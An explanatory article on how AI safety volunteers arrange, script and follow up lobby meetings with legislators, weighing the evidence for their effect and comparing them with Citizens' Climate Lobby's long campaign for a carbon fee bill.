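# Lobby days and constituent meetings held by AI safety volunteers

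## What a lobby day is and why volunteers think it works

On a lobby day, an organisation brings volunteers to a legislature for meetings it has arranged with legislators or their staff. Charities, conservation groups and space enthusiasts all hold them, and since 2023 people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have held them in several countries too. The National Council of Nonprofits, an umbrella body for American charities, says organisers usually brief the participants beforehand, give them printed material to leave in each office, and ask them afterwards how the meetings went. RepresentUs' *How to Take Effective Political Action* gives a sample timetable in which volunteers sign in at half past nine, spend an hour on training and role play, and see legislators or staff from one o'clock until four. Volunteers don't need experience, and Mass Audubon, a conservation group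 in Massachusetts, says organisers often pair first-timers with practised advocates.

A lobby day is built around constituent meetings, in which a legislator or the legislator's staff meets with someone who lives in the area the legislator represents. Constituents can ask for a meeting at any time of year. Americans can ask at least three offices, those of their Representative and their two senators, according to PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, a handbook for volunteers who want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

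Volunteers usually meet a staffer, an employee of the legislator's office, rather than the legislator. *Roles and Duties of a Member of Congress* (Petersen, 2022) describes the member as setting broad policy and staff as carrying it out, researching legislation and preparing material for the member to study. Staffers also have many other issues to follow. In the job advertisements used for the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), offices hiring a counsel, typically a lawyer who works on legislation, wanted one person to cover between three and nine policy areas. Staffers can rarely commit the member on the spot, and PauseAI tells volunteers to expect something like "I can't speak for the Congressman, but will get back to you".

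The volunteer presents the staffer with an ask, which is a request for a specific action. PauseAI's example is to ask the member to cosponsor a bill that would require evaluations of AI systems above a certain level of capability. A volunteer who has no bill to support can make a softer ask, such as that the member make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. This is much harder to check than cosponsorship, which anyone can look up, because nobody outside the office can tell whether AI safety has become a priority.

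A legislator cosponsors a bill by formally and publicly adding their name to it before any vote. In the House of Representatives, a bill has one sponsor, the member who introduces it, and any number of cosponsors, who can join until the committees handling the bill have finished with it. Members generally see cosponsorship as a sign of support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025). It is a weaker commitment than a vote, since a cosponsor can withdraw up to the same deadline and the bill may never reach the floor. But under a House rule, if a bill keeps 290 cosponsors (two-thirds of the full House) for 25 legislative days, its sponsor can have it placed on a special calendar. The Speaker must schedule at least one bill from that calendar in most weeks when the House meets.

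The AI safety volunteers include a maths teacher and an IT worker in Australia. People travelled from Idaho and Alaska as well as New York and California to PauseCon, the lobbying conference that PauseAI US held in Washington in April 2026. Humans in Control, an American group that began in January 2026, particularly wants students, parents and people from smaller cities and rural areas. The volunteers' requests range from ordinary legislation to international agreements that would stop some AI development. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee recalls that the organisers offered the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, as the moderate option. By this account, they told volunteers to lead with a global treaty halting the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and a request that members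 of Congress speak publicly about the risk of human extinction. Humans in Control wants a verifiable international agreement against building superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, unless there is strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

### Briefings, testimony and mass email

Advocacy groups also send their own employees to meet legislators, and from the outside these visits look much like those of volunteers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings that she gave to UK parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026 for ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. She usually went with a colleague and asked the people she met to support a campaign statement. An adviser like this brings expertise and a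 lot of practice, but may not live near the legislator's constituency and usually can't vote there.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes start from that missing vote. They write for PauseAI's international organisation, which is separate from PauseAI US. They imagine a ControlAI expert who persuades a member of the European Parliament that the danger is real, but she does nothing because acting would use up political capital and her own voters never bring the subject up. Six months of steady signals from constituents, they argue, would give her enough political support to act on the same briefing. They also cite a real example from a conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position and asked for more public support. One politician's remark to campaigners is weak evidence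 for a general theory, and asking for more public support can be a polite way of declining.

Unlike an office visit, testifying at a US House committee hearing requires an invitation from the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). In a companion guide on testimony, also titled *House Committee Hearings*, Davis (2015) adds that witnesses must generally file written statements in advance and that committees usually publish the transcripts. An office meeting produces no public transcript.

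State legislatures can be far more open. In Washington State, anyone may testify on a bill, in person or by video, and can sign up until an hour before the committee meets, according to the Washington State Legislature's *How to testify at a committee meeting*. A volunteer in Olympia, the state capital, could testify in the morning and meet with her own senator's aide after lunch. At the hearing she would make a short statement to the whole committee under the chair's rules, but she would have the aide to herself and could ask questions.

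Mass emails and petitions come from constituents, often in large numbers, but they involve no conversation. In *Why we do the Day of Action*, a piece for the space-exploration group the Planetary Society, Dreier (2022) contrasts these one-way requests with the exchange that a meeting allows. They also take much less effort. Tools described by da Rui and Fournes let a supporter register concern in a minute, whereas PauseAI advises volunteers to allow four to six weeks between requesting a half-hour meeting and holding it. The extra effort is thought to help, because someone who makes it will probably remember the issue at the next election. But it also limits the number of meetings. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers, compared with more than 5,000 calls and emails, and its figure for meetings does not separate those held by volunteers from those held by its employees.

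A meeting can fit more than one of these categories. If a constituent arrives with an organisation's employee who does half the talking, it is both a constituent meeting and a paid briefing, because the employee is informing the office and making a request. Using only one label would lose information. The meeting shows that the office has heard from a voter, but it is very little evidence that an untrained volunteer can win over a legislator, since the employee may have done all the persuading.

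PauseCon included both kinds of meeting. At the office of Robert Menendez, a New Jersey congressman, a constituent led the meeting, and the attendee who wrote *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* came along as a non-constituent. At the office of Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso, the same attendee and PauseAI US's organising director spoke on behalf of a constituent who could not be there. With no constituent present, the second meeting was a paid briefing, though the absent voter's name may have helped to get it scheduled.

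PauseAI's Australian chapter has people who will meet an MP on behalf of a constituent in any state, according to an Australian volunteer's comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. One Tasmanian was offered a meeting after sending a single letter and asked another volunteer to go instead. Such a stand-in is unpaid and need not be a constituent, so the meeting may be neither a constituent meeting nor a paid briefing. Because where visitors live doesn't show who pays them, it is worth checking both before treating a meeting as evidence of anything.

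### The argument in five premises

PauseAI gives volunteers a brief version of the reasoning. Members of Congress want to win re-election, so they need to know what their constituents think. Few people ever contact an office, let alone visit one, so those who do can have an outsized influence. Several claims are packed in there, and the full case for lobby days needs five:

1. Ordinary constituents can get the meeting.
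2. The office treats the meeting as a sign of what voters want.
3. The meeting raises the legislator's attention to the issue.
4. That attention becomes a public position or a vote.
5. Enough such positions change the law.

Access can be measured by counting meeting requests and the replies they get. The best method is a field experiment in which researchers randomly assign legislators' offices to receive a request either from an ordinary constituent or from somebody with money or an organisation behind them, then compare how the offices respond. A full timetable at a lobby day is weaker evidence, because a persistent professional may get meetings that a stranger sending an email would not. At PauseCon, for example, PauseAI US's organising director scheduled the meetings for at least sixty people.

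Getting a meeting doesn't guarantee that the office learns anything about its voters. Staff who meet a group of well-rehearsed visitors might conclude only that some organisation is good at getting people to turn up. To test the second premise, researchers have to find out what staffers believe, either by surveying them about which contacts they take seriously or by comparing how visited and unvisited offices estimate opinion in the district. Volunteers' own impressions are a poor guide because, as the PauseCon attendee concedes, staffers are hard to read and politeness is part of their job. One Australian anecdote is more encouraging. At the IT worker's first meeting, the staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although the volunteer knew of surveys in which about four-fifths of people were concerned about its downsides. If offices read silence as indifference, a few visits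 could considerably change their view of public opinion, but one staffer's remark is weak evidence that they do.

Even if the office concludes that voters care, the staffer may file the message without passing it on to the member. Speeches, committee questions and requests for hearings leave dated records, so researchers can count them before and after a visit. They also need to compare similar offices that nobody visited, because AI is in the news and attention may have risen everywhere. These counts will miss some real effects, such as a memo that a staffer writes for the member, which leaves no record outside the office.

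A member who pays attention may still decide against the volunteers. Petersen lists three goals that observers commonly ascribe to members of Congress, namely re-election, influence within Congress and good policy, and a constituent's visit bears mainly on re-election. He also notes that constituents' views differ in intensity and often conflict, and that most members weigh them against their own judgment. Cosponsor lists and recorded votes are the obvious evidence on this fourth premise. They are public and precise, but easy to misread. The National Council of Nonprofits credits one of its lobby days, with over 100 meetings in House and Senate offices, directly with winning new cosponsors for its bills. That may be right, but some of those members may have been about to sign anyway, and an organiser can't know which. Randomly assigning visits would address that problem.

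These four premises apply to each office separately, so lobbying can be worthwhile even if many requests fail. If, for example, half the requests that reach each of the four steps get past it, one request in sixteen ends in a changed position. That could be worth an afternoon of unpaid work.

Repetition helps less with the fifth premise, because law depends on the legislature as a whole. A bill can gather cosponsors and still fail to advance. By the time of PauseCon, the AI Risk Evaluation Act had stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee, and the organisers wanted volunteers to ask that committee's members to push for a floor vote. A treaty is harder still to secure, because the executive branch negotiates treaties and only the Senate considers ratification. A sympathetic House member can offer little beyond statements and hearings. Experiments on individual offices cannot show whether members'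 positions lead to law, so the evidence has to come from the histories of particular bills and from how often widely supported bills pass.

Campaigners do not claim that visits alone are enough. Mass Audubon warns that a single lobby day might not change a law immediately, and Humans in Control does not think grassroots pressure alone could produce the agreement it wants. PauseAI US expects most of its benefit to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies considered mainstream, which would make milder safety measures possible even without the treaty. On that view, a meeting can be worthwhile even if volunteers don't get what they ask for, but this makes it much harder to tell when a lobby day has failed.

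## How volunteers arrange, script and follow up a meeting

An American volunteer usually starts on the legislator's website, which may have a form for requesting meetings. If it doesn't, she emails or phones the office. PauseAI tells volunteers to call if they have heard nothing after two weeks, and assures them that anyone persistent enough will get a meeting. It gives no figures for how many people ask and never hear back. A volunteer who hopes to influence a vote should meet with the office at least a week or two beforehand. Because the wait for a meeting is usually four to six weeks, she needs to ask five to eight weeks before the vote.

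Members of Congress have offices in Washington and in the area they represent. PauseAI ranks an in-person meeting in Washington first, then an online meeting with Washington staff, then an in-person meeting at the district office, and last an online meeting with district staff. District staff mostly help constituents with individual problems, while Washington staff handle policy. PauseAI also says Republican offices are less likely than Democratic ones to offer online meetings.

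The founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, a small alliance of local organisations, recommends starting with the district office. A volunteer calls the office, meets someone there in person, and asks for the contact details of the Washington staffer who covers AI. She then meets that staffer by video. The founder says district meetings can often happen within a week. This approach is compatible with PauseAI's ranking, because the district meeting is mainly a way to reach the policy staff. It is probably the better route for someone who can't afford a trip to Washington.

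Before the meeting, the volunteer looks up what the legislator has said about AI, which AI bills they have cosponsored and which committees they sit on. Committees matter because the chair largely decides which bills a committee discusses, and many bills die because no member makes them a priority. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. A reader who had worked on AI policy in Washington objected that Akash had not mentioned committees, and Akash agreed that they are extremely important.

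PauseAI also wants volunteers to link AI to the legislator's interests, for example by raising job losses with a member who cares about labour and malicious use with one who cares about national security. García Martínez, who briefs UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, warns against changing the message to please a party, since people will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the speaker. A volunteer can follow both pieces of advice by adapting only her opening to the legislator. If she mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI, she can start with jobs, but she would be changing the message if she spent the whole half hour on them.

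### The half hour

PauseAI's sample agenda allows five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem, five for the ask and ten for questions. During the problem section, the volunteer explains that AI has advanced faster than many researchers expected, describes the danger, and says how it affects her. PauseAI's sample personal story comes from a parent who is frightened for a child's future. The volunteer then presents a solution and says what the legislator can do about it. In the last ten minutes, she asks about the legislator's priorities and what else is happening on AI in Congress.

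*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) contains a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the volunteer. The sheet's timetable gives two minutes to thanks, five to who is worried about AI, seven to key concepts, eight to solutions, and the last eight to the ask and questions. It has no slot for a personal story, which seems a mistake for constituents, because their own lives are the one subject they know better than any professional.

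Both timetables leave the ask rather late. Visits to congressional offices can last as little as 15 minutes, and PauseAI's agenda doesn't reach the ask until minute 15. Stating it at the start and repeating it later is safer. A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, and she now brings up practical next steps earlier.

Volunteers should also bring a short document to leave behind. PauseAI suggests a two-page summary. Akash, whose group had written a paper of more than 20 pages, wished he had brought a one-page version from the start. Many staffers asked him for draft legislation. Volunteers are unlikely to have written a bill, but they can bring the number of an existing one.

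### Asks and talking points at PauseCon

*PauseCon US*, PauseAI US's announcement of the April 2026 conference, advertised workshops on meeting with Congress and building grassroots support. Volunteers led with two asks, the treaty and the public statement, and kept the AI Risk Evaluation Act as a fallback. Some people at the conference considered the act a messaging bill, one that legislators introduce to make a point, while others thought it was solid regulation.

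Volunteers were also to ask members of the foreign affairs committees and the House's China committee for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for one on extinction risk and domestic regulation. Republicans controlled the committees at the time, so Democratic members had little power to grant these requests.

The organisers gave volunteers four points in favour of a treaty:

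- Beijing has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and has admitted as much in public.
- Washington and Moscow managed to work together during the Cold War despite their hostility.
- Governments could verify compliance, because the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile and has bottlenecks.
- Polls and public statements show widespread support for a ban.

The point about verification matters most, since neither government is likely to stop just because the other promises to. It is also the hardest for an ordinary volunteer to defend, because few constituents could answer a follow-up question about any of the methods proposed. De Simone, the PauseAI US organising director credited with the lobbying guide, mentions tracking chips, detecting large training runs and building reporting mechanisms into the chips.

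Connor Leahy, a guest speaker who campaigns on extinction risk from AI, advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because a treaty has to go through the Senate. One attendee thought this was a distinction for think-tank experts, and pointed out that "treaty" fits on a sign. Leahy has a point, because presidents can make some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a House staffer may say that the House doesn't vote on treaties. But most constituents can say "treaty" and add, if anyone objects, that they don't mind what form the agreement takes.

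The same attendee liked working in pairs, with one person explaining the technology and the other the policy. (Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American climate group, assigns roles for the whole meeting.) Pairing means that neither volunteer has to master both subjects. But if neither is the constituent, the office may hear very little from its own voter, so the constituent should at least open the meeting and make the request herself.

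### Lessons from professional briefings

ControlAI's staff have had far more practice at these meetings than volunteers have. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes their meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and handing over the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI scientists, and the heads of several AI companies. She then explains what worries them. If she opened with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would naturally ask how, and she would have to prove it with little authority of her own.

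This should work at least as well for volunteers, who usually have even less authority. Some parliamentarians reply that the chief executives are only hyping their products to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do so. This is a good answer about Hinton and the employees, but it leaves the executives' motives open to doubt.

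Volunteers can also take the appeal to experts too far. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* has them say that experts put the risk at between 10% and 50% and disagree only about how large it is and how soon it will come. But many AI researchers doubt that there is a serious risk, and a staffer who has met one may stop believing the rest of the pitch. García Martínez later gave better advice, which is to be open about how certain you are and to admit when a question falls outside your expertise.

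She also follows up persistently. An unanswered email usually means the office is busy, and she says nobody has ever been angry with her for writing again. Constituents can do the same, and they have only a few offices to contact.

Legislators need explanations they can repeat, because colleagues and voters will ask why they took a position. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI system learns from huge amounts of data, and even its developers understand little of what goes on inside it. A volunteer can learn this explanation in an evening, and it may be more useful to a staffer than a technical account, since the staffer has to pass it on to the member.

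Politeness makes meetings hard to judge. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, and Akash found the same with congressional staffers. Both look for actions, such as introductions to colleagues. García Martínez also counts public support for the campaign, which she got from about a third of the lawmakers she met. Akash took it as a good sign when staffers sent him work their offices were drafting. Volunteers can easily do the same. If the office has done nothing two months after a friendly meeting, the staffer was probably just being polite.

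Some of García Martínez's other advice suits volunteers less well. Torres describes the lessons as coming from more than 140 congressional briefings, but the briefings were in the UK, and 126 of the 140 were with parliamentarians. García Martínez could therefore test new arguments on staffers at little risk, whereas in Washington volunteers usually meet only a staffer. She also keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, which requires frequent meetings. Someone who visits an office twice a year can't learn that way, although an organisation could pool notes from many volunteers. The Torchbearer Community, whose members lobby under ControlAI's campaign plan, reports in *Our impact* dozens of in-person meetings with politicians, and it is building a training programme for new advocates.

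### A worked script

In this invented example, set in spring 2026, a hospital pharmacist meets the staffer who covers technology for one of her senators.

The volunteer makes her request at the start of the meeting: "Thanks for seeing me. I'm a pharmacist at the county hospital, and I've lived in the state for nineteen years. I'm worried that AI companies are building something they won't be able to control. I'd like the senator to say publicly that this could kill us all, and to back an international treaty to stop it. Let me tell you why."

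She hands over the list of signatories. "I'm not a computer scientist, so don't take my word for it. These people told the world in 2023 that AI could drive us extinct, and some of them run AI companies. They feed an AI data and it learns, but they can't look inside and check what it will do. I can't give a patient a new drug until the maker has tested it for years. My daughter is eleven, and I'd like someone to be that careful with her future."

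Then she repeats the ask and offers the fallback. "Would the senator make that statement? If that's too much for now, would he cosponsor the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal?"

The staffer promises to pass this on, but wonders whether stopping would just let China win. "If we stopped alone, it might," she replies. "I'm asking for a deal that both countries sign and both can check. We made nuclear weapons deals with the Soviets even though we didn't trust them. And if nobody can control this thing, it won't matter much who builds it first."

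When he asks how anyone would check, she admits that she doesn't know much about that. "As I understand it, the biggest systems need huge numbers of special chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. I'll send you two pages from somebody who knows more." Before she leaves, she asks what would make the senator take this up, and whether another office would be interested.

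Volunteers should prepare for questions about China. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), an analysis of public remarks by members of Congress, found both parties fixated on the country. Leahy told PauseCon about a rude staffer who asked whether his visitors were the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy agreed that a unilateral pause would be foolish and compared the problem to the Cold War, which apparently made the staffer stop and think. De Simone makes a related argument that superintelligence is less like a weapon than a doomsday device, which could end the world no matter who builds it.

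The pharmacist's reply works only if the staffer already accepts that nobody could control superintelligence. If he thinks American companies could control it, he has a good reason to want them to build it first, and she would do better to return to the question of control than to argue about China. The Cold War comparison is also imperfect, because arms agreements mostly limited weapons that both sides already had and could count, while this treaty would forbid something that doesn't exist yet. Counting chips may also become less reliable as chips improve and developers need fewer of them.

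### Extinction or nearer harms

The pharmacist mentions extinction in her first minute. Many people who share her fears would advise her not to.

PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying*, written for volunteers outside the United States, strongly agrees with her. It advises volunteers to call the situation an emergency and an existential risk, and to ask for a pause. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also campaigns on extinction risk, gives a psychological reason in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners pick up on the speaker's attitude, so people who seem ashamed of their fears invite others to dismiss those fears.

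Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, argues in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that most politicians have never heard of the danger and are easy to persuade once they have. More than 100 UK parliamentarians have signed a statement that includes the word "extinction". Experts had warned ControlAI that the subject was too extreme, and staffers and MPs had told García Martínez the same, saying nobody would sign such a statement.

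One commenter replied to Alfour that signing a statement isn't very impressive. The commenter looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found only one speaking about superintelligence. Another suggested that information may be enough to get a signature, but that legislators won't pass a law that costs companies a lot of money unless they share the underlying worldview. The signatures show that the early warnings were wrong, but not that blunt talk works better than a softer pitch, because ControlAI has not tried both on similar groups of legislators.

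Reports from Washington differ on how congressional staffers respond to talk of extinction risk and a pause. After speaking to 16 congressional offices, De Simone found them more receptive to extinction risk than one might expect, and occasionally even to a pause. He still chose his words carefully, presenting a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power. Another Washington advocate says that staffers tend to look blank and quickly end the meeting when a ban or pause comes up. These accounts may be compatible, since a staffer can believe in the danger and still think the remedy is hopeless. Akash met many staffers who seemed concerned but had no plans to work on the problem. He had usually put loss of control in a longer list of threats, and would emphasise it more if he did the meetings again.

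Others would start from harms voters already feel. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction risk, wants campaigners to approach people worried about their children or about data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says a message about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. The article also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction risk, and that popular causes such as halting data centres aren't necessarily good policy.

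The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that holding back in a first meeting can make sense if the policymaker might grant a useful request without understanding catastrophic risk. The essay also warns that caution easily becomes a habit. For example, about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for AI red lines, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. CeSIA refused to sign it. According to the essay, child safety was the main AI risk prioritised at a recent G7 meeting, and the ministers' declaration did not mention loss of control.

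That is some support for Leicht's worry. A father who fears extinction but talks only about chatbots and children may get a child safety bill that does nothing about superintelligence. If he is just as worried about chatbots, he should say so, because the staffer will probably find that concern easier to grasp. But his ask should address the danger he most wants to prevent.

### Follow-up and local coalitions

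PauseAI's follow-up has three steps. Right after the meeting, volunteers email their thanks and repeat their request. Two weeks later, they write again with any further information and ask whether the member has decided. After at least four weeks, they ask for another meeting if there is more to discuss, such as a bill that has since left committee. PauseAI also suggests sending regular updates between meetings, so that the office comes to rely on the volunteers for news about AI.

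The head of CeSIA thinks this repetition is essential, because a single half-hour conversation with a busy official changes almost nothing. The message should also come from several independent people. A few emails from people who don't know each other suggest a wider concern than ten from one pharmacist, which may show only that she is determined.

A local coalition is one way to supply those other voices. The Pittsburgh founder started in early 2026, spending two to six hours a week on it, and describes a fairly simple method:

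1. Write a short document setting out the coalition's mission, priorities and structure, and share it with prospective members.
2. Recruit a few local organisations and list them on a basic website.
3. Book a district meeting without waiting for the coalition to grow.
4. Bring one or two policy requests and a one-page summary, and leave with the staffer's contact details.
5. Keep sending the staffer useful news.

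PauseAI covers similar ground in its guide for local organisers, including how to approach other groups and speak at their meetings.

The founder had expected to need at least fifteen organisations. Recruitment slowed after the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union joined, but the small coalition was credible enough to get a first meeting. The staffer they met already worried about extinction risk and had been urging the member of Congress to take it more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. After an AI security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the founder sent the office news coverage and analysis, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who covers AI.

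The founder believes a newcomer could get a first meeting in about a month, but admits that this is a single case that has not yet produced a law or a public statement. A coalition can also make support look deeper than it is. When a musicians' union joins, a staffer can tell that its leaders agreed to lend its name, but not how many members care about superintelligence. Bringing two or three members to the next meeting would help.

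## Citizens' Climate Lobby as the model

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) volunteers in the United States have lobbied Congress since 2007, rehearsing their requests before meetings and returning to the same offices. CCL trains its volunteers carefully, reaches most of Congress and publishes a great deal about its work, so its record gives a rough idea of what sustained lobbying of this kind can achieve.

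CCL took its method from RESULTS, an American group whose volunteers lobby against hunger and poverty. Sam Daley-Harris founded RESULTS in 1980 and began coaching CCL three months before its launch, according to the Aspen Institute. RESULTS volunteers tried to persuade the press as well as Congress. In 1987 they got editorial writers from 28 newspapers onto conference calls with Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi pioneer of small loans to the poor, 19 years before he won the Nobel Peace Prize. They also campaigned for more US funding for anti-poverty work abroad. This is an easier request than a new tax or a treaty because Congress must decide on spending every year.

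CCL's founder, Marshall Saunders, went to his first lobby meeting as a RESULTS volunteer in 1994, and later described his terror as he tried to remember what to say. Saunders (2017), in *History and hope from CCL's founder*, admits that when he started his own group he hadn't thought about which legislation to support. His first 29 recruits, in and around San Diego, went through four asks in just over a year. The last was cap and trade with offsets, under which companies trade permits to pollute and can pay for reductions elsewhere. When six or seven volunteers met Congressman Bob Filner, he asked them to explain it. They couldn't, so they promised to leave him a video.

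In January 2009 CCL settled on carbon fee and dividend, a policy under which the government would charge fossil fuel producers and importers for the carbon in their fuel and pay the money out to the public. Most people can learn to give a one-minute explanation of it. AI volunteers who can't explain how to verify a treaty are in much the same position as Filner's visitors.

### How CCL prepares its volunteers

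CCL organises its volunteers into local chapters, more than 560 worldwide by its own count, and aims to reach every congressional district. A volunteer liaison usually sets up the meetings with a member's office and keeps in touch afterwards. Every month the chapters join a national video meeting. CCL's *Weekly Briefing* (2025) said the August 2025 meeting would include highlights from a conference talk, a list of actions for the month and time to send messages to Congress.

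Zakrzewski, in *How to meet with your member of Congress*, describes eight roles for a meeting, several of which one person can combine:

- The leader runs a practice session beforehand and keeps the meeting moving.
- The appreciator thanks the member for something they have done recently, which need not concern climate.
- The timekeeper asks how long the office has and warns the team when five minutes remain.
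- The notetaker writes down what the member or staffer says, and counts the open-ended questions that volunteers ask.
- The asker, who should be a constituent, makes the request and hands over a one-page summary.
- Others deliver letters from constituents, take a photograph and follow up with a thank-you card.

Zakrzewski wants the member or staffer to do most of the talking, whereas PauseAI's agenda has volunteers talking for most of the half hour. CCL's way seems better for a group that plans to return. After each meeting, the leader also sends the notes to the national organisation through a form, so CCL can learn from hundreds of meetings even though each volunteer attends only a few.

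Citizens' Climate Lobby's national organisation chooses a primary ask and some supporting ones each year, and says these can vary with a member of Congress's party. In April 2026 it arranged a separate virtual lobby day on which right-of-centre volunteers met Republican offices. Some volunteers' relationships with members last for years. Volunteers in Utah have hiked regularly with John Curtis, a Republican, since before he moved from the House to the Senate.

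CCL's lobby days are far bigger than any in AI safety. In June 2018, 1,200 volunteers lobbied 500 congressional offices, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Energy Innovation Act Progress Page*. More than 1,000 volunteers held 442 meetings in June 2024, and more than 800 held 402 in July 2025. At the most recent lobby day, on 28 July 2026, more than 750 volunteers held over 400 meetings, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *750+ grassroots volunteers visit Capitol Hill in support of climate action* (2026). Attendance has fallen by more than a third since 2018, but one CCL lobby day still includes twice as many meetings as PauseAI US counts in its whole history.

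The group also meets with offices that disagree with it. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Volunteer climate lobbyists hold 436 meetings in one busy day* reports that the June 2023 meetings included 205 Republican offices and 94 of the 100 Senate offices. An organised group of constituents can evidently get a meeting with almost any office in Congress.

### The bill's record

CCL lobbied for almost ten years before a member of Congress introduced its bill, the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act. Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat, introduced it in November 2018, about five weeks before that Congress ended, and sponsors reintroduced it in each of the next three Congresses. The House cosponsor data below excludes the lead sponsor and comes from LegiScan's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2018* (2018), ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019* (2019) and *Energy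 Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021* (2021), and the American Institute of Physics' *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act* (2023).

| Congress | Introduced | Democratic cosponsors | Republican cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | November 2018 | 6 | 3 |
| 116th (2019–20) | January 2019 | 85 | 1 |
| 117th (2021–22) | April 2021 | 95 | 0 |
| 118th (2023–24) | September 2023 | 32 | 0 |

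Citizens' Climate Lobby said the 2021 version of the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act had more cosponsors than any previous carbon pricing bill. But its 95 cosponsors were only a third of the 290 needed to use the House Consensus Calendar, and no version of the bill got out of committee. Support had also become entirely Democratic, a poor result for a group that puts so much effort into lobbying Republican offices.

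For the 119th Congress, which began in 2025, *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (Windorf and Ye, 2026) lists five bills covering several sectors of the economy, and CCL's is not among them. One of the five comes from Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican who cosponsored CCL's bill in 2018, and Salud Carbajal, the Democrat who introduced its 2023 version. Their new bill would tax carbon but, instead of paying CCL's dividend, would put three-quarters of the revenue into a fund mainly for infrastructure.

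The dates when members signed are more encouraging. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Energy Innovation Act Cosponsors Top 50!* reports ten new cosponsors in the twelve days after its June 2019 conference began. At other times that year, adding ten took between 3.5 and 10.5 weeks. In 2021, the bill went from 60 cosponsors to 70 in the six days around CCL's June conference. Meetings probably get some sympathetic members to sign, or at least to sign sooner. But CCL holds its lobby days when Congress is in session and members are around to sign bills, which might also explain the increases.

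The November 2019 lobby day looks less productive. After 480 meetings, four more representatives signed on as cosponsors, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Senate Climate Caucus announces membership; Documentary series on CCL*. Dividing four by 480 understates the success rate, because senators can't cosponsor a House bill and some of the House members had already signed. Still, the small gain suggests that by then CCL had won over most of the representatives it was going to.

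### Whether the caucus changed votes

CCL also tried to move Republicans through the House Climate Solutions Caucus, which it helped set up in 2016. Members met to discuss climate change, and CCL encouraged them to join in pairs, one from each party. Membership peaked at 84 in 2018, split evenly between the parties, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Past Progress*. Critics thought the caucus let Republicans look concerned without giving anything up. *GOPers Claim Climate Caucus Credentials* (Lavelle, 2018) reported that its Republican members averaged 16% on a conservation group's scorecard of environmental votes.

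In July 2018, the House voted 229 to 180 for a non-binding resolution calling a carbon tax harmful to the economy. Only four of the 43 Republicans in the Climate Solutions Caucus voted against it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* (2018). If all 43 had, the resolution would have failed. RL Miller of Climate Hawks Vote, which campaigns to elect politicians who take climate change seriously, called the caucus a joke.

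Steve Valk, CCL's spokesman, replied that party leaders would hold a "no" vote against a Republican when handing out committee places, and that getting a handful of such votes was a victory. Winchester (2018), in *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes*, makes a fuller case for CCL. No Republican opposed the same resolution in 2016, but six did in 2018, and its cosponsors fell from 155 in 2013 to 82 in 2016 and 48 in 2018. Winchester gives the caucus much of the credit for these changes. But the caucus can't explain most of the fall in cosponsors, which had happened by June 2016, only months after the caucus began.

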